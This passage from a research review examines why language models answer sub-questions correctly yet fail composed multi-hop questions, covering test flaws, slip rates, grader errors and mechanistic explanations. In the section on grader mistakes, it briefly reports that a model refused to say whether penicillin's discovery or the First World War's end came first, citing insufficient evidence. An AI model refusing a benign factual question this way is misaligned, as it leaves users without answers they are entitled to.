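Madhwal and colleagues state what makes a decomposition valid: a model that answers every sub-question correctly must end up with the correct answer to the composed question. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), in which a model works through MuSiQue questions step by step, relies on the same condition. If *A*(*x*) is the correct answer to question *x*, a chain has to satisfy

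*A*(*q*) = *A*(*q*₂(*A*(*q*₁))).

This assumes that each question has only one correct answer, and that the sub-questions keep every condition in the composed question and refer to the same time. Some of the ComplexWebQuestions examples that Jiang and colleagues print violate these assumptions or come close to violating them.

One of their sub-questions, "Who is the leader of France 2012?", has two correct answers because François Hollande succeeded Nicolas Sarkozy that May. Suppose a test asked where that leader was born, accepted either name for the first sub-question, and asked for Sarkozy's birthplace in the second. A model could answer Hollande to the first, Paris to the second, and Rouen, where Hollande was born, to the composed question. All three answers are correct, but if the test expected Paris for the composed question, it would record that the model got the parts right and the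 whole wrong.

The composed question in this example is "Who was the leader of France from 1979 until 2012?" Its second sub-question is which of two men, Sarkozy or Hollande, took office after 1979. The reference answer is Sarkozy alone, but Hollande did too. The sub-question omits the end date that should exclude him, so a model that correctly names both men gets no credit.

Another sub-question is "Who is Mexico's president right now 2011?" Without the year, it would refer to the president at the time of the test, while the composed question refers to 2011. A model could then answer both correctly with two different names. An outdated fact does less harm when neither question specifies a date. For example, the reference answer for where the Seattle Seahawks play is CenturyLink Field, which has since been renamed. A model that gives the new name is marked wrong on both the second sub-question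 and the composed question, which lowers its accuracy but creates no mismatch between the two.

If faulty decompositions caused most mismatches, different models should fail on the same questions, and correcting those questions should remove the mismatches. Tang and colleagues had people check and correct all 1,000 of their examples. Madhwal and colleagues also checked theirs by hand and removed ambiguous and time-dependent questions, but the models' direct and step-by-step answers still often disagreed.

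Sub-questions written by a program or a language model need to be checked for errors. *Hi-Q* (2026) describes a method that splits a question when the passages found for it are not enough to answer it. An audit of such cases found malformed sub-questions in 10% of them. The rate over all questions is probably lower, since these were the difficult cases.

A few remaining errors could still matter for the smallest gaps. Each of the three systems that Tang and colleagues tested had between 30 and 49 cases where it answered the parts correctly but the whole question incorrectly. In a set of 1,000 questions, an error rate of 3–5% would be enough to produce all of these cases, but only if nearly every faulty question resulted in this pattern, which is unlikely.

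### A list of candidates

Only the chain questions in ComplexWebQuestions split into two ordinary sub-questions. For the other types, Jiang and colleagues wrote the second sub-question from a template consisting of "Which one of the following", a condition and a list of candidates. For example, one composed question asks which of Reggie Bush's 2011 teams won Super Bowl XLIV. The first sub-question asks for his teams, and the second asks which of the Miami Dolphins and the New Orleans Saints won that Super Bowl. A model has an even chance of answering the second correctly by guessing, but the composed question has no such list to guess from.

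The second sub-question and the composed question have the same answer, so comparing their scores gives an idea of how much the list helps.

| Percentage correct | UnifiedQA, second sub-question | UnifiedQA, composed question | RAG, second sub-question | RAG, composed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (no list) | 38.7 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Combined conditions | 63.3 | 38.0 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
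| Superlative | 48.7 | 22.0 | 76.7 | 53.3 |
| Comparison | 25.6 | 8.7 | 35.3 | 26.5 |

On chains, the second sub-question was easier than the composed question by 5 points for UnifiedQA and less than 1 for RAG, compared with 9 to 27 points on the question types with a list. RAG's scores for superlatives and comparisons are all multiples of 1/30 and 1/34, so each type appears to have had only about 30 questions. But the gap was also wider than on chains for combined conditions, which had a larger sample.

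When a model guesses correctly from the candidates listed in a sub-question, the guess counts as a correct part and raises the compositionality gap. The published gaps of 15% for UnifiedQA and 12% for RAG combine all four question types, and it is unclear how much of each gap comes from the template. If the lists were the only cause, chains would have no gap, but at least one chain, the question about Corona beer and Mexico's president, does show the mismatch. One could measure the template's effect by adding the same candidates to the composed question or removing them from the sub-question.

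### Different passages for the parts and the whole

RAG's generator also received two passages for each sub-question but all four for the composed question. When RAG got the composed question wrong, it may have failed to join the facts or missed one of them in the longer input. The extra text could also have helped, for instance if a passage retrieved for the second sub-question mentioned the bridge entity.

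RAG gave the correct intermediate answer 61.9% of the time when it had the composed question and all four passages, compared with 56.5% when it had the first sub-question and two passages. If the longer input were a serious obstacle, the first figure should have been lower. The wording of the question changed along with the passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it makes the amount of text an unlikely explanation for most of the gap.

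Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the same ten paragraphs with all three questions, so a system had no more text to search for the composed question than for its parts. However, the eight distracting paragraphs share words with the composed question and may not be equally distracting for each part. For example, the paragraph on *True Lies* is very distracting when the question is which film has Schwarzenegger as a former detective, but easy to ignore when the question is about Guns N' Roses and *End of Days*.

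When a test supplies the same passages for the sub-questions as for the whole question, the paragraph that contains the final answer is an extra distraction on the first sub-question. A system trained to return final answers may pick "1999" from that paragraph even when the sub-question asks for a film. Reusing the passages can therefore make the sub-questions harder than they would be alone, which would add cases where a system answers the whole question correctly but gets a sub-question wrong.

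A researcher could control for both problems by asking every question twice, once with only the passages for one step and once with all of them. If the amount of text causes the compositionality gap, the gap should shrink when the sub-questions come with all the passages, because the model would then get more of the sub-questions wrong too. Jiang and colleagues kept the passages fixed in all their experiments, so their results cannot show whether the amount of text causes the gap.

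The inequality can be much larger for a system that searches for its own passages. In the unsettled cases from *Hi-Q*, searching with the whole question found all the necessary passages only 7.9% of the time, while searching with the sub-questions found them 42.7% of the time, with the same limit of five passages. The first figure is low partly because the method splits questions only after the original search has failed. Still, such a system could answer both parts correctly and fail the whole question only because its search for the whole question missed one of the facts.

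A system can also retrieve the right passage and still fail to extract the fact it needs. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) examined individual steps on three question sets and found this failure in nearly half of the deficient steps. Better retrieval did not solve the problem. A researcher who supplies equal passages therefore still has to check whether the model can extract each fact from them.

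### Naming the bridge entity

The second sub-question names the bridge entity, whereas the composed question only describes it. A model may be more likely to give the correct capital when asked about "Denmark" than when asked about "the country where *Hamlet* is set", even if it can identify that country as Denmark.

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models about 14,672 facts from Wikidata, then asked about the same facts using other names that Wikipedia redirects to the same article. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In other cases a model failed with the usual name and succeeded with the alternative. The models handled small spelling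 differences better than aliases and abbreviations. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7% of the pairs compared.

A description differs from an alias because working out what it refers to takes another fact. A model that can't get from "the country where *Hamlet* is set" to Denmark's capital has failed to join two facts, which is the failure the test is supposed to detect. Wording is a separate explanation only if some other feature of the composed question, such as its length or nested grammar, causes trouble. One could test this by asking for the capital of "Denmark, the country where *Hamlet* is set", which is just as long and nested but needs only one fact.

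A simpler control is to ask the composed question in more than one way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) reports this check for three small models on 20 chains.

| Correct out of 20 | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Second sub-question | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Composed question, one wording | 12 | 12 | 11 |
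| Composed question, another wording | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| All four | 12 | 10 | 9 |

Rewording the question lowered Qwen's compositionality gap from 40% to 30%, while Gemma's stayed at 45%.

Qwen and Gemma answered every sub-question correctly, so the last row also gives the number of composed questions they missed in both wordings, which is six for Qwen and seven for Gemma. Their gaps are therefore 30% and 35% even if a success in either wording counts. Wording explains some of the failures, but most remain. The estimates are rough because there are only 20 chains, and at least one has an extra step. That chain goes from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar, who killed Simba's father, so a model also has to work out who the father is.

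The older systems, DFGN and DecompRC, did worse on the second sub-questions than on the composed questions, even though the second sub-questions name the bridge entity. Other difficulties must have outweighed any help the name provided.

### Chance errors

Even a perfectly fair test can produce mismatches if the model sometimes makes unrelated mistakes. Imagine a model that knows every fact and always joins facts correctly, but gets 10% of all questions wrong through some slip, such as giving the wrong form of a name. Call the slip rate *s*, and suppose that a slip on one question has no bearing on the others. The model gets both parts right with probability (1 − *s*)² = 0.81. It gets both parts right and the whole wrong with probability *s*(1 − *s*)² = 0.081. Therefore

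compositionality gap = *s*(1 − *s*)² / (1 − *s*)² = *s* = 10%.

This model has no difficulty joining facts, but its gap is larger than DecompRC's 8.7%. Its slips also cause mismatches in the other direction. When it answers the composed question correctly, it gets at least one part wrong with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)² = 19%.

Slips may not be spread so evenly. Suppose the model never slips on half of the questions and slips 20% of the time on the other half, for example because they involve unusual names. The average is still 10%, but the gap falls to 7.8%, because requiring both parts to be right removes more of the difficult questions and leaves a set that is easier than average.

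The grader can also make mistakes. A grader that rejects 10% of correct answers at random has the same effect as a model that answers wrongly 10% of the time. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge answers, and one of them reviewed 225 of its decisions, including many deliberately difficult ones. Gemini had accepted only about 57% of the answers that the reviewer considered correct. Yu and colleagues also examined 251 apparent failures to join facts and attributed 70 (28%) to scoring or formatting. In another 27, the model had declined to answer. For instance, one model replied that it had insufficient evidence to decide whether the discovery of penicillin or the end of the First World War came first.

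### Asking the same question again

Chance errors should mostly disappear if the model gets several attempts at each question, whereas a model that cannot join the two facts would keep failing. In the example with a 10% slip rate, suppose the researcher asks the composed question in three wordings and takes the majority answer. The model then fails only if it slips at least twice, and its gap drops from 10% to 2.8%. With five wordings, the gap drops to 0.9%.

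Yu and colleagues reworded only the sub-questions, which is not enough. If slips are independent, this filter does not change the gap, because the model can still slip on the composed question. Their failure rates fell somewhat, which suggests that some failures came from shaky knowledge of the parts. The remaining failures may still include slips on the composed question.

Whether to reword a question or repeat it depends on how the model chooses each token. In many experiments, the model always chooses the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time it gets the same question, and only a new wording can expose a slip. If the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeating the question can expose slips too. Madhwal and colleagues, for example, collected seven answers to each composed question in part of their study.

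Rewording a single-fact question changes models' answers surprisingly often. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, including factual ones from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that were too close to the original wording or that failed two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of the remaining pairs they examined had the same meaning. The models always chose the most probable token, so changes in their answers came from the wording.

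GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was nearly the same with the original wording (38.3%) as when each question was scored by its most common outcome across the wordings (38.4%), but the two outcomes differed for 13.9% of the questions. The possible outcomes were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these differences were between incorrect and not attempted.

GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. The gains and losses together cannot exceed 13.9% of the questions, so it lost at most 6.9 percentage points out of 38.3, or 18% of its originally correct answers. The same calculation for TruthfulQA gives at most 7%. Slips on single facts could therefore be frequent enough to produce a compositionality gap of ordinary size. But SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model is probably more consistent on the better-known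 facts in many multi-hop questions.

Multiple-choice tests show similar instability. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models given each question in six wordings changed their answer at least once on 15–30% of questions.

Evidence from repeating questions word for word is harder to apply. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports that accuracy varied little over three runs, much less than when people reworded the questions. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as the results for GPT-4.1 illustrate. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tracks individual questions, GPT-5.1 switched between right and wrong on 118 of 200 questions (59%) over four runs. It was operating scientific simulation software, though, which offers many more opportunities for mistakes than recalling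 a fact. To estimate the slip rate in a multi-hop test, researchers would have to repeat the test's own sub-questions.

### Results a faulty test could and could not produce

Chance errors alone could account for most of the smaller compositionality gaps. These include the gaps of 8.7% to 17.6% for the three 2019 systems, 12% and 15% for RAG and UnifiedQA, and roughly 14% for Gemma-3-27B, as implied by Meng and colleagues' results. Lists of candidates and rejected wording could also contribute. Gaps of this size are therefore weak evidence that the systems sometimes failed to join facts, though they don't show that the systems always succeeded.

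The same explanation does not work for the opposite mismatch. If a system's only problem is that it makes slips at rate *s*, its compositionality gap is *s* and its whole-right, part-wrong rate is 1 − (1 − *s*)². We can therefore estimate *s* from the measured gap and calculate how many whole-right, part-wrong cases to expect. The next table does this for the three systems of Tang and colleagues and the two later ones that Deng and colleagues tested on the same questions.

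| System | Compositionality gap (%) | Whole-right, part-wrong rate expected from slips (%) | Measured rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 17.6 | 32 | 60.4 |
| DecompRC | 8.7 | 17 | 50.4 |
| CogQA | 11.9 | 22 | 49.8 |
| HGN | 6.6 | 13 | 41.9 |
| PCL | 3.75 | 7 | 40.9 |

The measured rate is about twice the expected rate for DFGN and more than five times the expected rate for PCL. A large difference remains under the looser score, where DFGN's gap of 10.4% implies a rate of 20% but the measured rate is 48.9%. The calculation assumes that slips are equally common on all three questions. For slips to explain DFGN's 60.4%, DFGN would have to slip on 37% of the sub-questions. A rate that high would mean that something about the sub-questions gave the system trouble, such as their unfamiliar form or the distracting paragraphs. Otherwise, the system must have reached many of its correct answers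 without being able to answer the parts.

These explanations also cannot account for the largest compositionality gaps. GPT-4o failed on most of the SOCRATES questions when it had to answer immediately, but answered 92.8% of them correctly when it could write out its reasoning. Faulty questions and references would have caused failures in both conditions, so they can explain failures on at most about 7% of the questions.

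Detkov and colleagues' results with two-fact chains are evidence against wording as the main cause. The models made no mistakes when the prompt contained the facts, although confusing wording should have caused errors there too.

If the failures were chance errors, they would also be equally common regardless of the number of facts, unless longer questions cause more slips. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments with short questions about well-known events, three models failed on 11–17% of 360 questions, a rate that slips could produce. Qwen3-8B failed on none, but it failed on more than two thirds of the questions that required six facts. Its slip rate on simple questions was evidently close to zero, so its failures on the six-fact questions must have come from the longer task.

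The clearest case is the model trained on invented biographies in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, which failed on almost all two-hop questions. It answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly, so it slipped on at most about 3% of them. Slips at that rate would leave nearly all of its two-hop answers correct.

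## Explanations that place the fault in the model

When a model can recall both facts but can't combine them, like the one trained on invented biographies, the cause must be something other than missing facts. Researchers have proposed several explanations. The model may never have been trained on composed questions. It may store the second fact in layers that run before the bridge entity has been computed. It may have learned that fact in a form that works only as a final answer. The outcome also depends on whether the facts, or the people they are about, ever appeared in composed text during training. These explanations overlap, but some have much better evidence than others.

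### No practice with composed questions

Jiang and colleagues measured their gaps of 15% and 12% after fine-tuning UnifiedQA and RAG's generator on both sub-questions and composed questions. They then repeated the fine-tuning without the composed questions and tried two substitutes. In one, they joined the two sub-questions end to end, with "#1" standing for the first answer, as in "Return the country where Limonese Creole is spoken. Which continent is #1 located?" In the other, they trained only on queries in SPARQL, a formal language for searching databases. These queries covered single facts and composed questions. All the scores below are for questions in English.

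| Fine-tuned on | UnifiedQA, first sub-question | UnifiedQA, second sub-question | UnifiedQA, composed | RAG, first sub-question | RAG, second sub-question | RAG, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions and composed questions | 32.9 | 49.1 | 33.3 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Sub-questions only | 33.3 | 49.3 | 17.0 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 34.0 |
| Sub-questions and joined pairs | 31.9 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
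| Formal queries only | 19.0 | 34.7 | 24.8 | 49.5 | 58.5 | 51.6 |

When UnifiedQA and RAG were trained without composed questions, they answered the sub-questions as well as before, but their scores on composed questions fell by almost half. Training on joined pairs recovered 8.7 of the 16.2 points UnifiedQA had lost and 19.9 of the 26.3 points RAG had lost.

The drop could mean that the systems had not learned to join facts, or that they had trouble with the wording. "Which part of Georgia does the artist that recorded Party Ain't Over live?" has one clause nested inside another, and the sub-questions do not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had taught the systems to recognize paraphrases, so practice with joined pairs carried over to natural questions. But a joined pair also gives practice in joining facts, since "#1" does not name the country. The improvement therefore fits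 both explanations.

The formal queries are more informative. Systems trained on them did much worse on the English sub-questions than systems trained on those sub-questions, yet answered more composed questions correctly. They had no extra practice with English wording, so the advantage must come from something else in the composed queries. Practice in joining facts is the obvious candidate, although any composed training can also teach shortcuts. A direct test would be to give joined pairs to the system trained only on sub-questions, because if it also failed on those, nested wording could not be the reason.

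Another possible cause of RAG's drop is that it was trained only on sub-questions, without the longer input that came with composed questions. But UnifiedQA, which reads no passages, also lost about half its score.

Lack of practice can't explain the original gaps, because those systems had trained on composed questions. It also can't fully explain the gaps Khandelwal and Pavlick found in language models, since each of their prompts contained ten solved examples of the composed task.

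### Facts in the wrong layers

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors for all the tokens, changes them, and passes them to the next layer. Within a layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then works on each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run through all the layers.

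Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones during a forward pass. Earlier research suggests that a model stores a fact mostly in the feed-forward networks of a few neighbouring layers. Suppose a model has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If it identifies John Lennon in layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife in layer 10, it can't retrieve that fact in the same pass. If it writes "John Lennon" first, the name enters at the first layer in the next forward pass, and layer 10 can supply Yoko Ono.

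Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for signs of this problem in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer without the first entity or without the first relation. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with 202 to 595 questions it answered incorrectly despite knowing both facts.

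To find out where the bridge entity appears, the researchers took the vector at the word "Imagine" from one layer and inserted it into another prompt that asks the model to describe an entity. If the model described John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present in that layer. It was present in at least one layer in 41–78% of cases, usually in the lower layers. The final answer typically appeared several layers higher, at the last token of the question. One would expect this order if the models look up one fact and then the other.

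There is weaker evidence that models fail because they complete the first step late. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

Biran and colleagues also tried to repair the failures with a method they call back-patching. They took a vector from a higher layer, inserted it at the same token in a lower layer, and let the forward pass continue from there. This lets the model use the lower layers a second time. Back-patching produced the correct answer in 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

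A failure counts as repaired in these rates if any combination of source and target layer works. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations, and some questions have few plausible answers, so some repairs could be luck. Comparing these rates with the repair rates from equally many arbitrary changes would show how many. Biran and colleagues point out that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

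Another of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. In 33–65% of the failures, they could read the correct final answer from the last token, although the model had written a different answer. The model may have computed the correct answer and then lost it. Or the method itself may have completed the lookup, since an inserted vector passes through more layers before the model describes anything.

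Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, divide the recall of a single fact into four stages and trace many two-hop failures to the last, in which the model extracts the answer at the position of the relation. On this account, a model can identify the bridge entity in time and still fail to extract the second fact.

Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation by controlling where a model learns its facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about people's spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the spouse facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplace facts. Then they trained all layers on composed questions and repeated the whole sequence. This should have stored every pair of facts in the right order, with the first fact in earlier layers than the second.

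The model still could not answer new composed questions. The loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answers, improved slightly but stayed near the level of guessing. Balesni and colleagues add that wrong order cannot be the whole problem. If a model stored facts in random layers, about half of all pairs should be in the right order by chance, and the ordinary fine-tuned model should have answered about half the questions.

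Training in stages also made the model worse at single facts and at composed questions with written reasoning. A separate experiment added a training target that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, so the experiment did not test whether having the bridge entity early is enough.

### Facts that work only as final answers

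*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a more specific problem, which may explain why putting facts in the right layers did not help. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all meaningless symbols, and gave each entity 20 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts, each presented alone, and on 273,600 composed questions. These questions used only 38,000 of the facts, so the other 2,000 appeared only on their own.

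Composed test questions then fall into four groups. Below, a "practised" fact is one from the set used to build the composed training questions, and a "stand-alone" fact is one that appeared in training only on its own.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy of the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Stand-alone | Practised | over 80% |
| Practised | Stand-alone | near 0% |
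| Stand-alone | Stand-alone | near 0% |

The model had learned the stand-alone facts and could use them as the first hop of a question, but not as the second. This was still true after 3.5 million training steps.

To explain the success with first steps, the researchers looked for the bridge entity inside the network and found it by layer 5. They then replaced its vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this swap ruined the answer. Later the model answered correctly despite the swap, so it had come to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it. Swaps using practised facts stopped ruining the answer when the model started to answer new questions of the first group in the table. Swaps using stand-alone facts stopped ruining it later, when the model started to answer questions that start from a stand-alone fact.

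The failure with second steps seems to come from how the layers divide the work. When the model answers a question about a single fact, it has found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into output. The researchers showed this by fitting one linear formula that predicts the last layer's vector from layer 5's. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but much worse for composed questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

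They confirmed this by blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge entity's position. When they did so in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on composed questions fell almost to zero. For single facts, the corresponding block had little effect in those layers but a large effect in the lower ones. So the model learns to look up a stand-alone fact in its lower layers, while a composed question requires the same lookup in the upper layers. A practised fact is available there because training on composed questions made the upper layers learn it too.

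This is a version of the wrong-layer explanation in which location is not the only problem. The upper layers must also be able to start from the vector that the first step produces, which differs from the vector of a written name. Balesni and colleagues trained the middle layers on ordinary questions in which the spouse's name was written out, so those layers may have learned to find a birthplace from a written name but not from a spouse the model had identified only internally. Balesni and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch between how the model represents an entity as the output of one lookup and as the input to another.

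The best evidence for the mismatch comes from an attempt to remove it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* briefly trained the upper layers further on the 2,000 stand-alone facts. It presented each fact as a pair of internal vectors, in the form these layers receive during a composed question. Accuracy rose substantially on both groups that had failed, even though the extra training contained no composed questions about these facts.

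### Running the same layers twice

A simpler fix is to use the same layers for both steps. A looped transformer feeds the output of its last layer back into its first for a second pass. The researchers gave layers 5 to 8 the same parameters as layers 1 to 4, so that what the network learns about looking up a fact in the first pass is also available in the second.

The looped model scored 97% on questions where only the second fact was stand-alone and 84% where both were. The second score is about 60% elsewhere in the study, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the standard model scored almost nothing on either group. Looping also worked on natural-language questions from Wikidata, with scores of 74–79% and 62–66% on the same two groups. As expected, it made the internal vector for a bridge entity more like the vector for that entity when it appears as ordinary input. Their similarity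 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that looping alone is not always enough for a model to compose facts. They built two separate worlds of 500 entities each and trained models on all the single facts from both, but on composed sentences from only one. A plain looped model correctly answered at most 1.2% of the composed questions about the other world.

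Their task was harder because no entity in the second world had ever served as a bridge, whereas nearly every entity in the earlier experiment had done so through some of its other facts. The models were also trained on only two to four composed sentences per fact, compared with about seven in the earlier experiment. The plain looped model had barely learned to compose, since it answered fewer than a third of the new composed questions even in the world it had practised.

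Zhang and Chen then designed Baton, a family of looped models. Between the two passes, a Baton model turns its internal prediction of the bridge entity into the vector that the entity's written name would have. This resembles writing the intermediate answer, except that the name never appears as text. At their best, two of the three variants correctly answered 98–100% of the questions about the second world, and they kept nearly all of that accuracy.

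They achieved this when training scored only the final answer. Language models normally learn to predict every token, and when trained this way, one of the two variants failed completely. The other reached 78% on average and then declined, although it could still recall both facts.

The failed variant shows how ordinary training can interfere with composition. After "the mother of Anna", a composed sentence continues with another relation, such as "birthplace", instead of the mother's name. The model therefore learns to predict a relation at the point where it should work out who the mother is. When Zhang and Chen removed this one target from training, accuracy rose from zero to a peak of 81–98%, but it later fell to 13% or less. A fix that works in a simplified experiment may therefore not work when developers train language models in the usual way.

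### Invented facts and natural facts

Balesni and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4o, on facts in ordinary English rather than symbols. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" followed by "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned the models on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 chains, the training also included the composed question, with and without written reasoning. The composed questions for the other 243 chains served as the test.

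The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the composed questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also calculate the loss, which was no lower for the correct answers than for answers shuffled at random among the test questions. This means the models did not give the correct city even slightly more probability.

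Llama 3 8B had some success after either of two changes. One put both facts of a chain in the same training document. The other skipped fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with those of ten other chains. The first change may have worked without the model joining facts, because a model trained on a document containing both "Russ" and "Showing" can learn to connect them directly. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude this shortcut from their test of real-world questions.

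A third experiment avoids that problem. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact of each pair, such as the favourite programming language of an invented person, and relied on what it already knew about the language. No text could have connected the person with the language's creator. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real-world facts, and answered about 20% of the composed questions correctly. If it succeeded only where it knew the second fact, it answered roughly 30% of the questions it had the facts for, which still leaves a compositionality gap of around 70%. But it had received no training on composed questions for this task, so it must already have been able to join facts.

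Balesni and colleagues were surprised that results differed between questions that combine two invented facts and questions with only one. The distinction between practised and stand-alone facts could explain this. A widely known fact about a programming language has probably occurred in many sentences that describe the language without naming it, so the model has had practice using it as a second step. The invented fact comes first, where a stand-alone fact is good enough. When both facts are invented, the model has had no such practice with the second.

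If this interpretation is right, models should fail to compose a natural first fact with an invented second one. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose two facts if either one is natural, but they tested only the case where the natural fact comes second.

### People who never appear in composed text

Researchers can't check how often a fact appeared in composed text in a commercial model's training data. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes an experiment that controls this from the start of training. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. They split these people into two groups, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. Both groups had ordinary biographies, but only one, the exposed group, also appeared in composed text.

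That text came in several formats. Some sentences named the friend ("explicit"), and others gave a fact such as the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend ("implicit"). The researchers also wrote the same information as database-style triples. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned it on questions about 75% of the exposed people, and tested it on the rest and on the held-out group.

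| Text added for the exposed group | Exposed, two-hop (%) | Held-out, one-hop (%) | Held-out, two-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Explicit sentences | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Implicit sentences | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Implicit triples | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Explicit and implicit, sentences and triples | 76 | 82 | 1 |

Composed text helped only with people who appeared in it, and only if some of it left the friend unnamed. Sentences that name the friend give the model no practice in finding the name internally. On the held-out group, the model stayed at chance under all nine combinations of formats that the researchers tried, even when it recalled 97% of the individual facts about those people. A model with the more modern Llama design showed the same pattern. In the basic test without added composed text, a GPT-2 model six times as large did no better than the small one.

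The 76% is weaker evidence of composition than it may seem, because the exposed people in the test were new to fine-tuning but had appeared in the composed text during pretraining. The model may have memorized the birthday of a person's friend as a single fact. The researchers also suspect that it learned associations specific to each person rather than a general method. Accuracy on three-hop questions never rose above 2% for either group, which supports this suspicion.

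The conclusion that latent composition requires exposure to composed text is too broad. Llama 3 8B combined facts about invented people who had never appeared in a composed sentence, and Baton did so for a whole unseen world. The held-out people had only held-out friends, so both facts in every question lacked exposure. Giving some held-out people friends from the exposed group would help identify the cause. If only the second fact needs exposure, the model should be able to answer questions about those friends.

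### Answers without an intermediate step

All these explanations assume that a model answers a composed question by finding the bridge entity first. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this assumption in Llama 3 3B, using examples the model had answered correctly. At each layer, they converted the model's internal vector into a ranking of possible next tokens and recorded the intermediate answer's position.

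The model seems to use two methods, one of which skips the intermediate answer. When asked for the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, it nearly always produced the English opposite as an intermediate step. When asked for the birth year of a film's director, it almost never showed a trace of the director. In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer was either clearly present or almost absent.

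Whether the model worked out the intermediate answer or in effect treated a two-step task as a single step depended on how it represented the task. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a linear formula from the vector of the input word to the vector of the final answer. The intermediate answer appeared less strongly in tasks where the formula fit better, and the fit accounted for 65% of the variation across tasks (*r*² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results.

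Across tasks, a stronger appearance of the intermediate answer was only weakly associated with higher accuracy (*r*² = 0.22). The intermediate answer was less visible in failures than in successes, but further analysis gave little evidence that its absence caused the failures. It may also have been present in a form that the first technique couldn't read, although a second technique gave similar results.

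Correct answers reached in a single step lower the compositionality gap, just as shortcuts do. Explanations based on layers and second steps apply only when a model answers in two steps, and the gap alone does not show how often that happens.

### Small experiments and large models

Invented facts rule out shortcuts, but they also lack features of ordinary training data that may help a model. A well-known fact occurs in thousands of different texts, while in the fully invented chains of Balesni and colleagues, each bridge person occurred in two facts and one composed question. They acknowledge that this may put too little pressure on a model to learn a general method. Fine-tuning may also store facts differently from pretraining, though they cite evidence that the two are similar in some respects.

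The size of the model also matters, and small experiments can't show how. *Physics of Language Models* tests models with a prompt that states three people's birth years and then says which other people were born in the same years. The model has to complete a sentence about one of these other people with the right year, and guessing among the three years would score 33%. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet the much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested made no mistakes on two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt. Other training could explain some of the difference, because the 8-billion-parameter models had received no instruction tuning or practice in reasoning.

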